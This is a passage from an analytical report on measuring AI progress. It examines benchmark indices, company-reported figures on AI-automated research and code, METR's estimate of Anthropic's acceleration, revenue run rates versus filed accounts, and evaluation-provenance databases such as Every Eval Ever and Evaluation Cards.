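This test may fail for the early years because too few models would still have four usable scores. If so, checking the early rate without developers' figures would require rerunning MMLU and the other old benchmarks on early models that anyone can still download, such as LLaMA.

### Artificial Analysis's index

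Artificial Analysis runs the tests for its Intelligence Index itself and publishes a breakdown by test for new models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its staff choose a small set of benchmarks and fix the weight of each, whereas Epoch derives its weights from the fit. Testing every model in-house also leaves fewer gaps in the data. In the data that Lin and Lin used, Artificial Analysis had results for 64% of the possible combinations of 605 model configurations and 14 benchmarks. The developers' reports covered only 10% of the combinations of 354 configurations and 148 benchmarks.

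When Artificial Analysis replaces benchmarks, it breaks the trend in its index, whereas Epoch's method can keep old and new tests on one scale. Artificial Analysis has also labelled some values, especially for older models, as estimates until it can run its own tests, so its index is of little use for the early years.

For recent models, the two indices are a useful check on each other because different people ran many of the tests. The indices still share some questions, including those in GPQA Diamond.

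## Automated research and revenue: figures only the company can measure

Outsiders cannot check how much code Anthropic's engineers merged in May 2026 or how much OpenAI's customers paid, although they can rerun most of the tests behind the capability indices, at least on models that developers still offer. Forecasters want such company figures because AI progress should speed up if AI systems do more of the work of building new ones, and because revenue shows what customers will pay for those systems. But according to *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

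### Shares of code

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google later gave figures of 50% and 75%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the company's code at over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

Anthropic's figure is the share of lines merged into production (accepted into the code the company runs) that its software can attribute to Claude. The software misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines it does not attribute to Claude include automatically generated files as well as human work. Anthropic's leaders have also said "90% or more", but that included scripts and experimental code. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, the company said in its stock-market filing that Claude wrote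 more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September. A contribution may be one line or a thousand, so the rise from 80% to 90% may come partly from counting contributions instead of lines.

The figures from Google and Anthropic may not be comparable, even though together they would form a smooth rise from 25% to over 90%. Anthropic was still in the low single digits months after Google claimed 25%, and it seems unlikely that Google was so far ahead. Google may have counted short completions that engineers accepted while typing.

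AI's share of code is also awkward to extrapolate. If people keep writing the same number of lines, the total is that number divided by (1 − AI's share). At shares of 25%, 50% and 75%, the total is 1.3, 2 and 4 times what people write. Going from 80% to 90% doubles the total, from 5 times to 10. A forecaster who plots the share will see its growth slow as it nears 100%, even if the total amount of code is growing faster than before.

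Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which allows a rough check on the 80% figure for Claude's share. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, engineers still wrote 1.6 times as much themselves as they merged in 2024, even though Anthropic says they now mostly direct and review. One possible explanation is that some of Claude's code was not credited to it. If engineers wrote no more by hand than in 2024, Claude's share would be at least 87.5%. The 80% figure is therefore probably too low, as Anthropic says, though both numbers come from the same company records.

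Neither number measures how much faster the work is going. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it reflects quantity but not quality.

### Ratings by the companies' own models

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which covers research and development as a whole. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index rates tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 no person takes part. By August, Claude had reached level 4 for 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

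Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method.

The 26% figure is sensitive to the rater's judgement because so much of the work is one level lower. If 90% of the work is truly at level 3 or 4, and the rater wrongly rates a tenth of the level 3 work as level 4, the true share at level 4 is about 19%, since 19 + 0.1 × 71 ≈ 26. The same leniency in February would have pushed that month's figure above 1% unless level 3 work was still rare. The main worry for the trend is therefore that the rater became more lenient between the two dates.

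Anthropic also uses its models to judge whether Claude succeeds in coding sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, against 51% for Opus 4.5. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The percentage therefore depends heavily on which moments the company picks, and the improvement between models on a fixed set is more informative.

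OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "according to our measurements" it had an automated research intern, meaning a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take an experienced researcher a few days. OpenAI had set itself this goal the previous autumn, with a deadline of September 2026, and decided for itself that it had met the goal.

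OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents succeeded. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks are much shorter than "a few days". The success rates also leave out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. For example, if the classifier reached a verdict on 60 of 100 sessions and marked 48 as successes, the chart would show a success rate of 80%. If half of the other 40 had also succeeded, the real rate would be 68%.

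The post also says that OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour. The figure counts agents' running time, so eight hours of failed work add as much as eight hours of successful work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

| Figure | What it counts | Who judged it |
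|---|---|---|
| Google: 25%, 50%, 75% | New code generated by AI | Google |
| Anthropic: over 80% (May 2026) | Lines merged into production | Anthropic's attribution software |
| Anthropic: over 90% (September 2026) | Contributions to the codebase | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: 26% (August 2026) | R&D work at level 4 or above | Anthropic's models |
| OpenAI: research intern (September 2026) | Whether a system has reached a set ability | OpenAI, with an AI classifier for task success |

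Nobody can convert these measures into one another. If Claude wrote nearly all of a company's code but people made every decision about it, the code share would be near 100% and the R&D index near zero. OpenAI's claim is a yes or no, so it cannot be used to calculate a growth rate. Both companies' publications mention Epoch AI, and OpenAI used Epoch's list of research activities to sort its agents' work. Epoch supplied only the categories, and the companies did the measuring.

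### What outsiders have found

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) is the closest outside test of the research claims. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

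This does not refute OpenAI's claim of success, which covers only well-defined tasks under human direction. The study used different models and open-ended questions, and its agents had no researcher to correct them. Two papers are also far too few to estimate a success rate. The study does add an assessment by the people best placed to judge the work, who had no stake in the model. They thought the work inadequate even though the code ran, and a classifier that looks for completed tasks could easily have counted it as a success.

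Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied software development more widely. According to a September 2026 account by MIT Sloan, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. A forecaster who measured output by activity would have reported an increase of up to 2.8 times, rather than the 1.3 times shown by releases. Anthropic's count of merged lines lies somewhere between these two measures. The study does not cover AI laboratories, so its ratio can't be used to correct Anthropic's eightfold figure, but it suggests that the figure overstates the increase in output.

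Companies also survey their staff about how much AI increases their output. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees in its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In May METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report to argue that the danger from automated research was low. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

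By October, informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat system had produced a figure of 12. The Indian Express gives this as the average gain that staff reported, while Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives it as the upper limit, although both were summarising the same METR report. METR considered the answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

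Forecasters care less about how much work the agents do than about whether the models are improving faster. Before METR's study of November 2026, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of its pace. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that estimate very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have risen to only 1.2 times its earlier level without AI.

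The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. METR estimated a pace of 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, with an interval that includes both 1.5 times and 2 times. But METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

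Anthropic's incentives differ between these figures. Reporting that Claude writes a high share of the company's code advertises Claude as a programming tool, while a high rate of acceleration may bring obligations, because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. A forecaster should therefore not expect all of Anthropic's errors to be in the same direction, though none of this shows that anyone there deliberately skewed a number.

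Mowshowitz also lists successive estimates of the acceleration: at least 1.5 times in Claude Opus 5.5's documentation, about 1.7 in Haiku 5.5's, and 1.9 from METR. The last two measure the same quantity, and Infobae reports that METR's is higher because it included new models that Anthropic has not released. Since METR's estimate is a reanalysis with extra data, the two figures do not separately confirm that the pace has nearly doubled. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 also does not show that the pace rose between the two estimates.

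All these ratios depend on the earlier rate, and METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 25% higher than the one METR used, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. METR also notes that the index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, could exaggerate the real improvement.

Individuals can speed up by much more than a factor of two while the overall pace only doubles. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would take 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half the original time. Anthropic describes this effect itself and says that human review of code has become a bottleneck. But other pairs of numbers would also produce a doubling, so the calculation cannot confirm the staff's estimate.

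METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access to their models. Its judgement here is more independent than its data. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the company's redactions in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can repeat METR's time horizon calculation on published data, whereas here they have to trust METR.

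### Revenue: one company, several totals

Forecasters get revenue figures from company statements, accounts filed with a regulator and reports from unnamed sources. Company statements and unnamed sources usually give a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, often by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12.

For a company that is growing fast, the run rate is far above the revenue it has booked. Let r be the present run rate and g the factor by which revenue grows in a year. If growth is steady, revenue over the past 12 months is

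r × (1 − 1/g) / ln g.

If revenue grows steadily by a factor of 13 over a year, the run rate at the end is 2.8 times that year's revenue. If it grows by a factor of 3, the run rate is only 1.6 times the year's revenue. A series made up entirely of run rates shows the right growth as long as the company measures them the same way each time, but a series that begins with booked revenue and ends with a run rate overstates growth. If revenue grew 13-fold in the year between the two points, the mixed series would show a 36-fold increase.

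Nobody outside Anthropic could compare its statements with its accounts until late 2026, when it filed the prospectus that the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires before a company sells shares to the public. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports revenue of $4.59 billion for 2025 and $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

| Measure of Anthropic's revenue | Amount |
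|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | $4.59 billion |
| January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion |
| October 2025 to September 2026 (calculated) | About $35 billion |
| July to September 2026, multiplied by four | $67.8 billion |

The filing can be used to check the company's earlier statement, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*, that its run rate had reached $5 billion by August 2025. Nine-month revenue in 2026 was up about 1,200% on the year before, which puts the first nine months of 2025 at about $2.56 billion. Subtracting the $1.16 billion reported for the first half leaves $1.4 billion for the third quarter, or $5.6 billion a year. Because the 1,200% is rounded, this estimate could be off by a few hundred million dollars, but it fits the claim well. The comparison tests the company's honesty and arithmetic more than it independently measures revenue,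 since the run rate and the filing both come from its own books. US rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing, but the quarterly figures may be unaudited.

The filing also shows that growth slowed during 2026, which the headline rate doesn't show. Revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third. It grew 2.4-fold from the first quarter to the second, but only 1.5-fold from the second to the third. Using the same filing, a forecaster who extends the headline rate of 1,200% would multiply revenue by 13 over the next year, while one who extends the latest quarter's growth would multiply it by 4.6. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, the company warned in its prospectus that growth could decline.

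OpenAI's most widely repeated figure has much less evidence behind it. On 29 September 2026 Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Reuters repeated the number and credited Axios, but OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it, so the two outlets amount to one report. Similarly, if two of Axios's sources had read the same internal slide, they would count as one. "Recurring" revenue can also leave out one-off sales that a run rate includes, so listing the $70 billion beside Anthropic's $67.8 billion in a table could misleadingly suggest that the two companies are level.

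The AI Futures Project, whose main forecasts rest on METR's time horizons, uses revenue to compare its scenario *AI 2027* with events. The scenario gives revenue figures for its fictional leading company over time, so readers can see whether real companies are ahead or behind. Comparing a run rate with a year's booked revenue would throw this off by about five months, whether revenue is growing 3-fold or 13-fold a year, because a year's revenue roughly reflects the run rate of half a year earlier. Revenue is also an indirect sign of ability, because it rises when a company finds more customers or gets more chips to serve them, even if its models stay the same.

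### Evaluators, auditors and what they would check

Anthropic has promised to let outsiders examine more of its internal figures. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to what its own staff have. Their tasks would include monitoring key metrics. OpenAI has pledged to do the same.

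An embedded evaluator could test the R&D Automation Index with fairly little work. If people rated a random sample of 200 tasks without seeing the model's ratings, a share near 26% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from the 19% in the earlier example. Repeating the exercise on tasks from February would show whether the model's ratings had become more lenient.

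METR's study came first, but McCandlish wrote that it is separate from the embedding plan and began well before it. He also promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and its position under its safety policy. That report would also come from the developer, but it would be useful to compare with METR's.

Other remedies rely on auditors. Under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it. Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. An auditor reviewing safety practices would not check the figures in this section unless instructed to.

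Anthropic's stock market listing has so far brought the most concrete change. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). As a listed company, it must now publish quarterly results and audited annual accounts, so forecasters can replace its run rates with booked revenue. The claim that Claude writes over 90% of code contributions also appeared in the filing, which gives the company a legal reason to be careful with it. But the financial audit does not cover that claim.

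## Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards: recording where each score came from

Nobody has to file benchmark scores anywhere, so a forecaster who wants to know whether two scores came from the same run usually has to search through papers and announcements. In February 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities, IBM, Hugging Face and elsewhere, launched a public database that records where each score came from. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes its format and contents. By May the database held about 230,000 results under 22,235 model names.

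The coalition also runs Evaluation Cards, a website that combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and points out what is missing.

### One record, block by block

Each record covers one evaluation run of one model and has up to five blocks:

| Block | Contents |
|---|---|
| Source | Who published the result, whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score from a document, and how the evaluator is related to the developer |
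| Model | The developer, the model's name, and whether the evaluator used a hosted service or ran the model locally |
| Settings | Temperature, maximum answer length, number of samples and so on |
| Results | The score, its uncertainty, the metric's range, and whether higher or lower is better |
| Items (optional) | Each question with the model's answer and its mark |

Another field names the harness. LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, scored 63.7 on MMLU with one harness (HELM) and 48.8 with another (lm-eval-harness). Researchers at Hugging Face traced the gap to the harnesses only after a long investigation, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. Every Eval Ever gives each score its own record with a harness entry, so a reader can see at once that the harnesses differ.

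The results block has to define the metric because the same name can refer to different calculations. Llama-2-7B's perplexity on a standard text is 5.47 if the evaluator averages the model's errors over tokens, or 8.79 if the average is over words.

The item block can reveal problems that an overall score hides. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results question by question with HELM's published records. On one benchmark, both sets of records had 1,000 items with the same ID numbers, but none of the questions were the same. A newer version of a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows before HELM drew its random sample. The researchers noticed because each item record includes a hash, a code calculated from the question's text and correct answer.

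On another benchmark, the model Pythia had an official score of zero because all its answers began with a line break, which the software treated as the end of the answer. The rerun gave a low but nonzero score.

### Duplicates, corrections and blanks

The database gives every record a unique ID. If a new record has the same model, benchmark, metric and evaluator as an existing one, the software warns of a likely duplicate but still accepts it, and analysts decide which records to merge. For example, if somebody submitted a third MMLU score for LLaMA 65B without naming the harness, the database would accept it with a warning and leave the harness blank.

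This suits a database with many kinds of users, but anyone who averages the records without checking for copies will count them as separate measurements. Copies are probably common, since about 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a site for reading research papers, and Türkoğlu found that more than half of the technical reports he examined had copied comparison scores from other reports. Model names are also inconsistent. The 25 most-tested models include both "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 results, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604.

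Nobody can edit a record once the database has accepted it. To correct a mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one stays, with a link to its replacement. Maintainers can mark a faulty record as retracted and give a reason, but they don't delete it. A forecaster can therefore repeat an old analysis on the old data and see how much the corrections changed the trend. When Batzner and colleagues described these rules, no dispute had yet tested them.

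If a setting is unknown, contributors leave it blank instead of guessing. However, the software that converts results from lm-eval-harness enters zero for any question without a numeric score and marks the answer as wrong. An analyst who recalculated a model's score from the individual questions could therefore get a figure that is too low.

Many fields are blank, though the exact share depends on how they are counted. IBM Research writes that providers named the hosting platform 2% of the time and disclosed settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time. The 2% is an average that gives every result equal weight, while the temperature figure (23%) gives equal weight to each of the 31 formats the data came in. Calculated the second way, the platform figure is 27%, slightly higher than the one for temperature.

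### What the June 2026 audit found

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited 101,955 results for 5,816 models. In the table, a score entry is one combination of model, benchmark and metric.

| Finding | Share | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Only one party had reported a score | 98.2% | 49,865 model-benchmark pairs |
| At least one setting needed for a rerun was missing | 96.5% | 50,461 score entries |
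| Rerun settings filled in, developers' reports | 0.0% | 180 pairs reported by both sides |
| Rerun settings filled in, third parties' reports | 16.6% | The same 180 pairs |

The 98.2% figure understates how often leading models are independently checked. The database includes thousands of little-known models that are rarely tested more than once, whereas 19 organisations had reported results for GPT-5. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 41% of the 401 models had results from at least two organisations.

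Name matching also affects this figure. In a check of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, the software correctly identified 98.3% of the models but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. If it treats two spellings of one benchmark as separate benchmarks, two reports of the same model's score on that benchmark will look like two unconfirmed scores.

The 96.5% comes from a lenient test. For an ordinary benchmark, Reuel and colleagues required an entry to report only the temperature and the maximum answer length. They did not require the random seed or the harness, although the harness caused the 15-point gap between LLaMA's two scores. An entry that passes may still lack the information needed to rerun the evaluation.

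An exact zero for developers is suspicious. Developers may well disclose less than outsiders, but a contributor who copies a score from a table can easily miss a temperature given in a footnote. The EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* describes every undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made", which is too harsh if some details were lost in copying.

Reuel and colleagues also report that the typical benchmark has 3 of 28 documentation fields filled in (10.7%). This mostly reflects gaps in the database, which has descriptions for 211 of its 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description had 93% of the fields filled in, compared with 11% for the others.

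Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. This may be the most worrying result for forecasters, because agentic benchmarks include the coding tests in many trend series.

### How often reports disagree

Reuel and colleagues give two rates of disagreement between parties, 7.2% and 51.9%. Both can be right because they have different denominators.

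More than one party had reported on 1.8% of the 49,865 pairs, or about 898. Of these, 7.2% (about 65) contained at least one disagreement. The other rate, 51.9%, is for groups of scores from different organisations for the same model, benchmark and metric. The scores disagreed in 94 of the 181 groups.

Each group belongs to one pair, so at most 181 of the 898 pairs had scores to compare. The other 717 or more could not show a disagreement but are still in the denominator of the 7.2%. In such a pair, one organisation might have reported accuracy and the other a different metric. The 94 disagreements fall in only 65 pairs because a pair can have several metrics. The higher rate is the better guide to how often two parties disagree when their scores can be compared.

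Both rates count a disagreement when the highest and lowest scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is 5 points on a percentage scale. This threshold ignores sampling error. A year's AIME competition has 30 questions, so two more correct answers add 6.7 points, which counts as a disagreement even though luck could easily explain it. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, so a 4-point gap there is a difference of about 640 questions, which doesn't count even though luck is a much less likely explanation.

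The flag also becomes more likely as more parties report. Suppose all the parties measure the same true score, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2 points. Two reports will differ by more than 5 points about 8% of the time. With five reports, the highest and lowest will differ by more than 5 points about 39% of the time.

It would be better to divide each difference by its standard error, as Epoch did when it checked developers' GPQA scores. But many records lack the information needed to calculate the standard error.

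Some of the disagreements may not be real. Reuel and colleagues mention that Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. But Llama 3.2 comes in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so these could easily be scores for two different models.

### Six reports, two runs

The following example, with invented numbers, shows what a forecaster gains by tracing reports to runs. Six sources give a score for the same model on the same benchmark:

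| Source | Score | Run |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's announcement | 83% | A |
| Developer's model card | 83% | A |
| Rival's comparison table | 83% | A |
| Site that collects scores | 83% | A |
| News article | 83% | A |
| Outside evaluator | 77% | B |

Suppose a single run has a standard error of 3 points. A forecaster who treats the six reports as independent divides this by √6, while one who counts the two underlying runs divides it by √2.

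| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six reports | 82% | 79.6% to 84.4% |
| Average of two runs, independent errors | 80% | 75.8% to 84.2% |
| Average of two runs, errors correlated at 0.5 | 80% | 74.9% to 85.1% |

Counting runs lowers the estimate by 2 points and makes the interval nearly twice as wide. The last row is probably the most realistic, because both runs used the same questions. With that row's correlation, the effective number of reports is only 1.3.

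Evaluation Cards itself counts reports, including copies of the same run. Its summary page shows the median of all reported results, which would be 83% if all six reports were in the database. That median would stay at 83% even if the outside evaluator's run had scored 50%. A more detailed page, described in the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers*, gives an average with a 95% interval across the reports. By the usual formula, that interval would run from 80% to 84%, and every further copy of run A would make it narrower.

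Copies can also make a trend steeper. Suppose the developer's run also scored 6 points more than the outside run for last year's model, but only one source reported each run. The average of the reports would be 3 points above the outside run last year and 5 points above it this year, which adds 2 points of growth that appear in neither the developer's runs nor the outside evaluator's.

An analyst can trace a report to a run by comparing the dates, harness, settings and decimals of the scores. Item records are the best evidence. Two separate runs at a normal temperature will hardly ever produce the same wording on every question, so two identical sets of answers almost certainly come from one run.

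### What "verified" can mean

Epoch's database also records sources, but for most scores it takes from elsewhere, it gives little more than a link. That is often enough to tell that a score was copied, but not to repeat the test.

ARC Prize verifies a score by running the test itself, which leaves little doubt about who ran it or which harness they used. This makes its scores much more reliable than those in a database that accepts copied scores, but it verifies only results on its own benchmarks. Every Eval Ever includes 1,020 results from ARC Prize's leaderboard, so a forecaster who finds the same score in both places has found only one measurement.

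Organisations that submit results to Every Eval Ever through their own Hugging Face account get a verified checkmark, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. The checkmark confirms who submitted the results, not that anyone repeated the test.

Hugging Face labels each score on its model pages as submitted by the author, submitted by the community or independently verified. However, a model's author can reject or hide other people's results on the model's page, and so could leave only the favourable ones visible.

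The coalition has a tool for copying scores from Every Eval Ever to these pages. The tool reports a conflict if the page already has a different score for the benchmark, and labels the new score "already present" if the two match. An independent run that exactly reproduced the developer's result would apparently get that label too, although it would be the most useful kind of confirmation.

### What the records cannot settle

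The contributor declares the evaluator's relationship to the developer, which Reuel and colleagues list as a limitation. The label also omits a lot, since a developer testing a rival's model counts as a third party, and so did Epoch when it ran the OpenAI-funded FrontierMath on o3. Batzner and colleagues list no separate field for who funded a test or who had seen the answers.

The formula in the Evaluation Cards paper's appendix marks a score as having several reporting parties if it has more than one record, even if both records come from the same organisation. The mark therefore does not prove that there were several runs. GPT-5's results on MATH-500, a mathematics test, come from three organisations and range from 84.7% to 98.9%. The lowest is from LLM Stats, which only collects scores, and the highest is from Artificial Analysis. Donahue's audit relied mainly on the same two sites, so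 it is not fully independent of the disagreements in Evaluation Cards.

When records leave a question open, someone has to rerun the test. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing everything in their database would cost between $4,000 and $370,000. They assume 1,000 questions per evaluation and 20 tokens per answer, and they leave out agentic tests and reasoning models. Their highest estimate allows $1.60 per evaluation. At the same price per token, an evaluation of a reasoning model that wrote 10,000 tokens per answer would cost $250. Agentic tests can cost far more. The most expensive of ARC Prize's GPT-6 Astra runs cost nearly $50,000, so $370,000 would pay for seven such runs.

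Outsiders can't fully rerun a private test because they don't have the questions. They also can't check the answer key, which is a serious drawback given how many errors reviewers found in FrontierMath. The hashes in the item records could help a little. If two evaluators published hashes for a private test, readers could confirm, without seeing the questions, that both had used the same ones.

A benchmark with a public part and a private part would avoid some of these problems. Outsiders could rerun the public part, look for errors in it and check that their harness works. The private part would show whether a model had learned the public answers. For this to work, the designers should write all the questions first and then split them at random, so that neither part is harder. Scale's public and private coding tasks do not meet this condition, because they come from different sources.

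The parts also need to be large. With 500 questions in each and a true score of 80%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a model would have to gain roughly 5 points from memory before the gap became statistically significant. The designers would also have to replace private questions from time to time, since testing a closed model means sending them to its developer's servers.

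### Who uses the records

So far the records have mainly served people who study evaluations. Batzner and colleagues mention a study of benchmark saturation that used their data. Evaluation Cards, which was still in beta in June 2026, is based on the same records. Hugging Face's model pages can also display scores from the records for four benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues say they are in contact with CAISI and UK AISI, but do not say that either uses the records in its assessments.

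A score's source has little influence on the main inputs to forecasts. METR's time horizon trend uses only METR's own runs, so it has no different sources to weight. The Epoch Capabilities Index mixes sources. Epoch decides which source to use for each benchmark, and the index's formula then counts a developer's score the same way as an independent one.

A forecaster who wants to account for provenance could start by merging copies of the same score. Using only well-documented scores is not yet practical, because 1,763 of the 50,461 entries in the June audit had all the settings that Reuel and colleagues looked for.
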